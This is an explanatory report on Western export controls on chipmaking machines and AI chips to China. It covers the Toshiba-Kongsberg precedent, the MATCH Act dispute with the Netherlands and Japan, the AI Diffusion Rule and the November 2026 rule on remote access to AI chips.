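The sale became public in 1987. A Pentagon official estimated that it had advanced Soviet propeller technology by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new anti-submarine equipment. Those figures are uncertain because Soviet engineers were also making submarines quieter by other means and because Japan disputed the American view of the damage.

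Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group for at least two years. The Reagan administration objected that the ban would make allies less willing to cooperate, and American companies that relied on Toshiba parts lobbied against it. The final penalties were narrower, banning imports only from two subsidiaries, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading. The executive order, held by the National Archives, also barred the US government from buying from the subsidiaries or their parent companies for three years. The import ban expired in December 1991, according to the Federal Register (1996).

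Japan and Norway responded to American pressure by tightening enforcement, whereas Britain and France had ordered their companies to defy Washington in 1982. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and began reviewing its export licences back to 1970. Both governments had already agreed to keep such machines from the Soviet Union, so the United States was pushing them to enforce their own policy rather than adopt another country's.

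### The understanding of 2023

The Dutch government had restrained ASML once before the October 2022 controls. ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to China lapsed in 2019, and after the Trump administration lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte, the government did not renew it. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so the government needed no new rule to refuse, and ASML lost no existing business.

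Controls on immersion DUV machines were harder to agree on because Wassenaar members had not already committed to them and Chinese factories were already large customers. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to follow. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial rules as "hammers in the background".

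Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Dutch rules for ASML's better immersion machines and some deposition tools took effect on 1 September, almost 11 months after the American ones. Chinese factories used the delay to stockpile machines, and European and Japanese toolmakers' sales to China rose. Both governments controlled goods outside the Wassenaar list in 2023, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* maintains that neither can. The Dutch relied on a provision of EU law that lets a member state act alone on grounds of public security.

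In October 2023 the United States went further and claimed authority over some older ASML immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained no American parts. The Dutch government took back the licensing decision in September 2024, when it began licensing those models itself, so ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington. Chinese buyers still faced much the same restriction.

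In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted shipments from more than 30 countries whose controls it considered comparable, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. The exemption rewarded governments for having their own controls, while companies in countries without comparable controls risked falling under the US rule. Congress had tried something similar in 1988, when it offered largely licence-free trade to countries with adequate controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) notes that the executive branch had not certified any country.

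The Biden administration made a different concession to South Korea and Taiwan by giving Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their factories in China with restricted equipment. The waivers weakened the controls but spared the companies from having to abandon plants that had cost them billions of dollars.

| Subject | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Denied to China | Matched: the Dutch have licensed no deliveries |
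| Better immersion DUV machines | Restricted | Matched in 2023, after a delay |
| Other advanced chipmaking tools | Restricted | Partly matched |
| Named targets | Chinese companies on the Entity List | Equipment rules that do not name China |
| Servicing in advanced Chinese factories | Forbidden to American toolmakers | Still allowed, with some limits |
| Goods made in other countries | Covered by the foreign direct product rule | No equivalent rule |

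Allied governments matched American controls most closely on sales of new machines and less closely on servicing. A ban on servicing would take away revenue that ASML and Tokyo Electron already earn and could force them to break contracts. Looser servicing rules also give them an advantage over American toolmakers, because a Chinese factory choosing between two etching machines has good reason to prefer the one whose maker can still repair it.

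Some former officials and researchers want a permanent body to settle such differences. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a successor to CoCom that would coordinate controls on China and Russia. It could reduce stockpiling by having every member's rules take effect on the same day. Lind and Mastanduno oppose the idea because joining would force governments to choose publicly between Washington and their largest trading partner, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse. Washington would then have to accept a gap in the controls or penalise an ally.

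The informal arrangement depends on officials who know both the technology and their foreign counterparts, but CSIS reports that many of BIS's experienced negotiators have left and that the agency has cut back its staff's contacts with other governments. Some members of Congress have lost patience with negotiation, and a bill introduced in April 2026 would impose American rules on allies that do not adopt matching ones.

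## The MATCH Act dispute between the United States and its allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline for the Netherlands, Japan and any other ally that makes essential chipmaking machines to restrict exports to China as tightly as the United States does. If an ally missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that ally's companies. As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

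### What the bill would require

Press reports disagree about the bill partly because its text has changed. The first draft, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), is dated 27 March. In April the bill's main House sponsor, Republican Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder replacement, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

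| | First draft, March | Substitute, April |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies identify the machines and factories | within 60 days | within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Policy on exports | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in listed factories | Denial | Licence required |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
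| Expiry | after 5 years | after 5 years |

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the first draft would give allies until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension. The substitute would give them until 17 August, or 16 October with the extension. To grant an extension, officials would have to certify that an ally was already taking concrete steps to adopt the controls.

The Senate sponsors' summary, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), gives a 150-day deadline and names five companies, like the first House draft. Reports from December still conflict on the deadline. UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym* gives 150 days, while Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives eight months (about 240 days). Congress has not yet published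 the final text. The longer deadline seems more likely, because Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that servicing will need a licence, as in the substitute.

Both versions combine two kinds of control. The first covers equipment and components going anywhere in China if no Chinese company makes a comparable product in high volume. This includes immersion DUV lithography machines, even older ASML models that many Chinese factories can still buy. The March draft also listed cryogenic etching tools, but an amendment removed them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban left, although the substitute also covers the advanced tools that BIS already controls.

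The second kind covers Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and all plants of the named chipmakers and of Chinese toolmakers, whatever they want to buy. Naura and Aishengna could therefore lose imported components for their own machines. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, but would not exempt plants built after the law took effect.

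If an ally did not comply, Washington could apply its export controls to almost any modern chipmaking machine. The bill covers foreign products with any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold is 25 per cent. It also covers machines that contain a chip presumed to have been made with American technology or equipment. Most chip factories use American tools, so a Japanese etching machine with no American parts could be covered because of the chip in its control unit. The Commerce Department could also restrict how foreign toolmakers use American components. For example, it could let ASML buy light sources from its American subsidiary Cymer only for machines not going to China.

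An ally that later adopted matching rules could have the American ones lifted. If US officials decided that it had weakened its rules, including through lenient licensing, they would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. The Dutch government could keep issuing ASML's licences, but only while its decisions satisfied US officials.

It is unclear how much servicing the softer rule would allow. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote advice, software updates and training. The substitute calls for a presumption of denial on exports but sets no such policy directly for servicing. A later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean the standard used for exports, which would stop most servicing, or one standard for both American and allied companies.

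### How it reached the defence bill

BIS had not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, and the Trump administration had considered loosening them. ChinaTalk describes the MATCH Act as the first major attempt by Congress to write chip controls into law. Senators introduced their version on 8 April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the House bill by June.

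The bill gained momentum in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days over personal conduct that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Huang disputes that the person worked for China. The scandal had little to do with lithography machines, but it made members of both parties more willing to support restrictions on China. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, and he had not previously signalled support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

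Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for the last half century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law unless negotiators remove it from the bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got another chip bill removed from that year's bill. In a separate dispute, twelve senators want to remove the defence bill's provisions on military cooperation with Israel (Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). The Dutch government expects the vote in mid-December.

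### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors object mainly that controls aimed at named companies let Chinese chipmakers buy through subsidiaries and front companies, or order a machine for an old factory and later move it to an advanced one. A countrywide ban would make the buyer's identity matter much less.

Their other complaint is that allied governments permit work that the United States forbids, above all servicing in China's advanced factories. The bill's supporters think Washington has given the Dutch and Japanese long enough to follow its rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that endorses the bill, accuses foreign suppliers of free riding on American restraint. A common deadline would also protect the Dutch and Japanese from each other, because neither would have to stop selling first.

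Senator Ricketts's office argues that American companies are losing business because allied competitors take over the sales they give up. That argument fits Tokyo Electron, which has direct American competitors. But no American company makes machines comparable to ASML's, so the argument does not fit ASML's lithography business, which would bear much of the cost.

The sponsors' argument is stronger for lithography because it rests on what the machines can do. SMIC uses immersion DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who also endorses the bill, notes that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest.

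A law would also be harder to reverse than a BIS rule. Both versions of the bill expire after five years, which is longer than any recent American policy on AI chips has survived. ChinaTalk expects the law to make American policy almost immutable because no president could relax the controls alone, but this overstates how long they would last, given the expiry date.

### What the allies object to

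The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell. In May the government told parliament that it wants agreement with as many countries as possible, but that each country ultimately decides which export controls its own security requires. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma raised the objection with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in June, as The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports. In November the government formally rejected the bill.

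Sjoerdsma also told parliament that it "doesn't add up" for the United States to impose new limits on allies while sending very advanced AI chips to China, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, would partly address this complaint by blocking sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. But it seems to allow sales of the H200, the older chip that the Trump administration has licensed, and President Trump already opposed selling Blackwells.

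The Dutch parliament has taken the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the bill replaces partnership with coercion, according to Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*. The cabinet decided to send its own letter a day later. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing controls.

The European Commission has joined the Dutch in asking Congress to drop the bill, and Jetten says several other European countries support them. Germany has a direct interest because the bill could also cover Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML with optics and lasers. European officials fear they will not be able to make their case to Congress before the vote.

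Japan has more to lose from the bill than South Korea. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and Japanese companies supply critical parts for China's first immersion machines, so Japan could lose sales of both tools and components. For South Korea, the bill exempts the existing Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix and restricts their Chinese competitors in memory. South Korea would face the deadline only if its companies made equipment on the American list.

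### What ASML could lose

Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue range from 27 to 33 per cent, probably because some count only machines and others include servicing. On total revenue of €32.7 billion, that is €8.8 billion to €10.8 billion. For 2026, ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, with about 20 per cent from China, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie*. That would be roughly €9 billion, so China's share has fallen mostly because ASML's sales elsewhere have grown so fast.

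IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. This is best read as an upper limit, because ASML's Chinese revenue includes dry lithography machines for ordinary factories and work for foreign-owned plants, and the bill would not affect much of that business. The loss would also depend on how freely Washington licensed servicing.

ASML could replace some of the lost sales. Its management expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity, so other customers might buy the machines that Chinese companies no longer could. But much of that demand is for EUV machines, and customers who want those cannot use a production slot for an immersion machine. Servicing revenue is even harder to replace because the machines are already in China.

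Hindustan Times argues that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. This objection applies less to ASML than it would have in 2024, when about 40 per cent of its equipment sales were to China. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's total revenue rose by 55 per cent. Losing Chinese sales is a greater danger for companies that depend more on China, including Applied Materials, which the bill is partly meant to help.

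### Memory, ordinary chips and Chinese machines

The bill would restrict far more than AI chips, because factories use the same immersion machines for many other products. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it would struggle to expand that output without new machines. Chinese chipmakers could also move machines from 28-nanometre lines to AI processors. In that case the bill would slow Huawei less than its sponsors hope, and carmakers would face more of the shortage.

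Memory is the more urgent concern because prices are already soaring and buyers are counting on new Chinese supply. CXMT has 9 per cent of DRAM revenue. If its share of chips is about the same, a lack of spare parts that cut its output by a fifth would reduce world supply by nearly 2 per cent, which could raise prices noticeably in a market with no spare capacity.

CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled DUV machines, so a ban on new lithography sales would not affect memory supply soon. The effect on memory prices in 2027 and 2028 depends mostly on the bill's restrictions on servicing and other tools, which Congress has softened. American officials could license repairs at memory plants and refuse them at SMIC, but this would help YMTC, which has been on the Entity List since 2022.

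Critics also predict that the bill will speed up China's switch to domestic equipment. Much of this switch would happen anyway because of Beijing's rule on buying Chinese equipment. The bill would increase the incentive to switch most in lithography, where Chinese suppliers are weakest. It would also cut those suppliers off from foreign components, which the sponsors see as a way to stop them from benefiting from the protected market.

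Cutting off servicing could also help Chinese toolmakers learn from ASML's machines. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that Aishengna would probably take over servicing the existing machines. Aishengna could hire ASML's local engineers, take machines apart and study their operating data. Nobody knows how long the machines would run without ASML. A licence for routine repairs would keep ASML's engineers in the factories and give Chinese companies less reason to learn to service the machines themselves.

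Supporters can reply that the bill would still limit how many AI chips China can make. Industry insiders say that only about 40 per cent of advanced chips made with immersion DUV machines work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Bernstein's David Dai thinks that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with these machines. Additional machines would therefore give China more current-generation AI chips rather than better ones. China is short of AI chips, so limiting their number would matter.

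### Retaliation and resentment

Sjoerdsma does not expect Beijing to punish the Netherlands if the bill passes. His talks with Chinese ministers left him with the impression that they hold Washington responsible. This gives the Dutch a reason to let the deadline pass, since Beijing could treat matching rules as a Dutch decision. The Hague could blame the Americans for rules imposed from Washington, but it would lose control over ASML's licences.

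China is more likely to retaliate against the United States. A vote in mid-December would come less than a month before the truce on rare earths expires on 10 January. But Beijing might wait, because American officials would still have months before they had to impose anything on allies. The delay would also let Chinese factories order more machines. The bill would require officials to report steps against stockpiling before granting an extension, although ASML's full order book may limit stockpiling more than that requirement would.

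European governments have not settled on a response. Sjoerdsma wants the EU to examine quickly how it can protect itself. The toughest option would be to forbid companies from obeying the American rules, as Britain did during the 1982 pipeline dispute. ASML, which needs American components and customers, would then have to break either European or American law.

Jetten ruled nothing out when asked whether the Netherlands would use ASML's position as leverage, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. The threat would be serious because American chipmakers also depend on ASML's machines. But the Netherlands is unlikely to carry it out, since it would lose some of its best customers.

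Defenders of the bill can point out that other disputes strain these alliances more. Tariffs, Greenland and the war in Ukraine are much larger issues than lithography and have divided the United States from European governments, so one more dispute may change little in the overall relationship. Export controls are more vulnerable because the United States relies on Dutch officials to license ASML's machines and investigate what happens to them, and a government that complies under protest could do both half-heartedly.

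The dispute also gives European companies a reason to remove American technology from their products, as satellite manufacturers tried to do. The MATCH Act would make that very difficult, because replacing an American laser with a German one would achieve little if the machine's chips still came from factories with American tools. European toolmakers would have to find chips made without those tools, which China is working harder than any other country to produce.

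## Ranking countries by access to AI chips

The MATCH Act targets allies that make chipmaking machines. Many more countries only buy AI chips or host data centres that use them, and US officials worry that companies there will smuggle the chips to China or rent them to Chinese customers. From October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but not to other buyers. The US government has since published two rules that sort countries in different ways, and has made deals with individual governments.

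### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country belonged to.

The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve of the partners were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers in the favoured group needed no licence as long as their ultimate parent company was also based in the group. A Polish company's data centre in Germany, for example, would not have qualified.

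At the bottom were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, whose applications faced a presumption of denial. Everyone else was in the middle group, which had about 150 countries by the count in Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* They could buy chips up to certain limits, set in total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limits convert as follows:

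| What the limit applied to | TPP | Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company's chips in one country by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Globes describes the 50,000 as an annual quota, but in the text it is the total for all three years. Newer chips would have used up the limit faster. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so a country would have been limited to fewer than 15,000 of them.

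Small orders and approved companies' chips did not count towards the country limit, so a country in the middle group could have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), BIS set the limits for approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. Universities and hospitals could have bought the chips they wanted, but companies would have had to train the leading models in the favoured countries.

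The rule also restricted large cloud companies. A company from the favoured group could get approval to build anywhere outside the bottom group, but could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power in the middle group and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Brazil and up to 250,000 in the middle group in total.

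Approved companies had to meet strict security standards and show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. A data-centre company in Malaysia or Poland that wanted a large allocation of American chips would have had to stop relying on Huawei for this equipment.

### A line through the European Union

The favoured list included ten of the EU's 27 members. The other 17, including Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, faced limits that did not apply to Germany or Spain. Gibson Dunn places Cyprus in the bottom group because it was still on the arms embargo list.

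Gibson Dunn explains that the US government believed the countries in the middle group had not yet adopted controls on AI chips like those in the favoured countries. This is hard to reconcile with EU law, because all members share one export control list and goods move freely between them. However, national authorities issue the licences and check the buyers, and some do this better than others.

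The European Commission complained that the rule reduced some EU members to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Israel was also in the middle group, although Nvidia and Intel design chips there. Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* called the decision a severe blow and noted that Ukraine was in the same group. Nvidia and AMD argued that restricted countries might turn to China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they could not necessarily count on American AI.

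On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left the text in its regulations until November 2026, when it formally rescinded the rule. The limits never stopped a sale, so any damage to American relations came from countries learning how Washington had ranked them.

### Chips in return for investment

The Trump administration signed an AI agreement with the UAE in the same week that it dropped the rule. Under the agreement, the US would approve chip exports, and the UAE would match its spending on data centres at home with investment in American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips.

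The Commerce Department considered turning these deals into a general rule. A draft described in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules, shoots down reports* would have allowed quick approval for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s. Medium-sized buyers would have needed authorisation before applying for a licence, and might have had to accept inspections. A company planning a cluster of 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, while its government negotiated security assurances with Washington. The draft emerged in March 2026, and the administration withdrew it little more than a week later under pressure from the American AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

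Tom's Hardware calculated that requiring matching investment would double the price of the chips. That overstates the cost, because the investment, such as a data centre in Texas, can earn money for its owner. But the requirement suits countries with a sovereign wealth fund much better than poorer ones, even if the poorer ones have good customs enforcement.

In July 2026 BIS promoted the UAE from a group of countries it considers risky to one it mostly reserves for close allies. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that BIS cited the country's defence partnership with the United States, including its support for the American military operation Epic Fury. BIS also cited the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion.

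Most Emirati companies still need a licence for AI chips. The exemption covers government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), and G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that the exemption for the two Emirati companies lasts only 270 days, until 6 April 2027. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval like other Emirati companies.

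Membership of an American-led group has not guaranteed similar treatment. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration, and the UAE and Qatar joined in January. The declaration is not binding and gives its members no right to buy chips. Within a year, the United States had imposed new restrictions on two of the first signatories, Singapore and Israel.

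### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips, which IFP estimates provide about a quarter of China's AI computing power. One part of the rule applies worldwide, and another applies to particular countries.

Under the rule's worldwide part, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It equals only about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's standard racks. Law firms' summaries differ on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips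 And Data* (2026) refers to a single company, while most others use the plural "companies".

The threshold is far too low for training a leading model. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about 10²⁵ operations. If 758 H100s worked at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would need:

10²⁵ / (758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds

One training run would take about 13 months. Splitting the work between sites would not help, because the threshold also applies to data centres that operate as a linked pool.

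Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre's operator will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt, which could help ByteDance and Alibaba, but both also build advanced AI models.

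Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, as National Law Review points out. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

The country part of the rule extends the ordinary licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This brings the number of countries subject to the requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American-owned buyers in the five countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An exporter that files them can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre in Johor without a licence, but needs one to supply a Malaysian company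 there.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | No licence for most buyers | No country licence |
| Poland, Portugal | Limited | No country licence |
| Israel | Limited | No country licence, but a barrier for its chip designers |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Limited | Licence, decided case by case; American-owned buyers exempt |
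| UAE | Limited | Licence, presumption of approval; listed buyers exempt |

Israel's problem is getting its chips made. The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence before they deliver certain advanced chips, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Holland & Knight explain that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, because Israel is not in the qualifying country groups. An Israeli start-up that has its AI chips made at TSMC may therefore face immediate delays, while the American companies' design centres in Israel should not. The UAE joined one of the qualifying groups in July, so an Emirati designer appears to have a route to authorised status that an Israeli one lacks.

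BIS's authority to make the rule is in doubt. It previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) also describes signs of a split in the government, because BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A court might overturn the rule, but a data centre that wants more Nvidia chips has little to gain from defying BIS in the meantime.

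BIS also says that some rentals have been illegal since October 2023. Its 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads this to include chips for a data centre that provides more than half its computing power to such an entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as the discovery of a ban that nobody had noticed. Companies that built data centres believing such rentals were legal may now have to report themselves.

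### How Malaysia has responded

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, and its government has chosen to cooperate. "We will comply," its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in an interview cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia is negotiating with Washington and has pledged to tell data centres not to serve companies the United States has blacklisted. Data centres will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

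In July 2025, well before the November rule, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). At the time it faced a 25 per cent American tariff and warnings about rerouted goods, so the threat of export controls was only one of its reasons for requiring permits.

The bank CIMB estimates that the rule could, in the worst case, take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027. This case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and that companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The national effect would be small, since the economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but individual companies could lose most of their business. A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre company that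 supplies Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase.

Many operators now want American customers. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose main customers include ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its client base by mid-2027, according to Mint. If others follow, the rule will make the region's data centres more dependent on the United States. Some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

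### South Korean factories in China

South Korea was in the favoured group as a buyer of AI chips, but its memory makers still depend on American permission to run their factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. Both had a standing authorisation to receive American equipment without applying for each shipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke the authorisations at the end of the year. BIS said it would license equipment to keep the factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

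Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the companies then received annual licences. The factories have kept operating, but their owners plan investments several years ahead and can now be sure of supplies for only one year at a time. Washington can reconsider the licences every year, perhaps during a dispute over something else.

A stricter policy could also help Chinese competitors such as CXMT and YMTC. If the Korean plants fell behind, Chinese customers would have more reason to buy from these companies. The ban on upgrades already has some of this effect, although it also keeps newer technology out of factories that Beijing might seize or pressure.

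### Have restricted countries bought Chinese chips?

Nvidia and AMD predicted in 2025 that countries with limited access to American chips would turn to China. There have been several announcements and offers, but little sign of large deliveries.

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal. Huawei was also seeking buyers in countries that the United States had not restricted. Later that year it announced plans to sell its Ascend 950 in South Korea, which was in the favoured group. McGuire found no large Chinese-run cluster of AI chips outside China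 as of December 2025.

Huawei had few chips to export. To match the Diffusion Rule's limit of 50,000 H100s for a single country, it would have had to deliver about 100,000 of its Ascend 950-series chips, which are roughly half as fast as H100s. Supplying ten countries at that level would have taken about a million chips, or two-thirds of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Chinese companies were already waiting for those chips.

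American pressure also discouraged buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned that using these chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because they were probably designed or made with American technology. A foreign data centre that bought them risked losing its supply of Nvidia chips.

None of this tests the Diffusion Rule, because no country reached its limits. The November 2026 rule is only two weeks old. The Gulf is a better test because buyers there have needed licences since 2023. G42 moved away from China, removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But the United States offered G42 something much better than Huawei could. A country that Washington refused outright might choose differently, especially once Huawei has surplus chips.

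### Is ranking worth the resentment?

The first argument for ranking countries is that China can use or obtain restricted chips through other countries. After the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Some of these chips served local customers and American cloud companies, but others served Chinese customers or were smuggled onwards. In one case described by Mint, an American officer inspecting servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse was shown dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. Prosecutors say the company involved had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

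BIS cannot check every data centre. In 2025 it had eight export control officers abroad, including one for all of Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and hopes for 65 a year later. With so few inspectors, it makes sense to require licences where the risk is highest. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export control status, which gives their governments a reason to do some of the checking.

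Supporters of ranking also worry that models will be stolen. A data centre that trains or runs a leading model holds its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and anyone who copies them has the model. The Diffusion Rule therefore required approved data centres to detect tampering with their hardware and undergo annual outside security checks. The November rule dropped that system, so it addresses who rents the chips more than how well their owners guard them.

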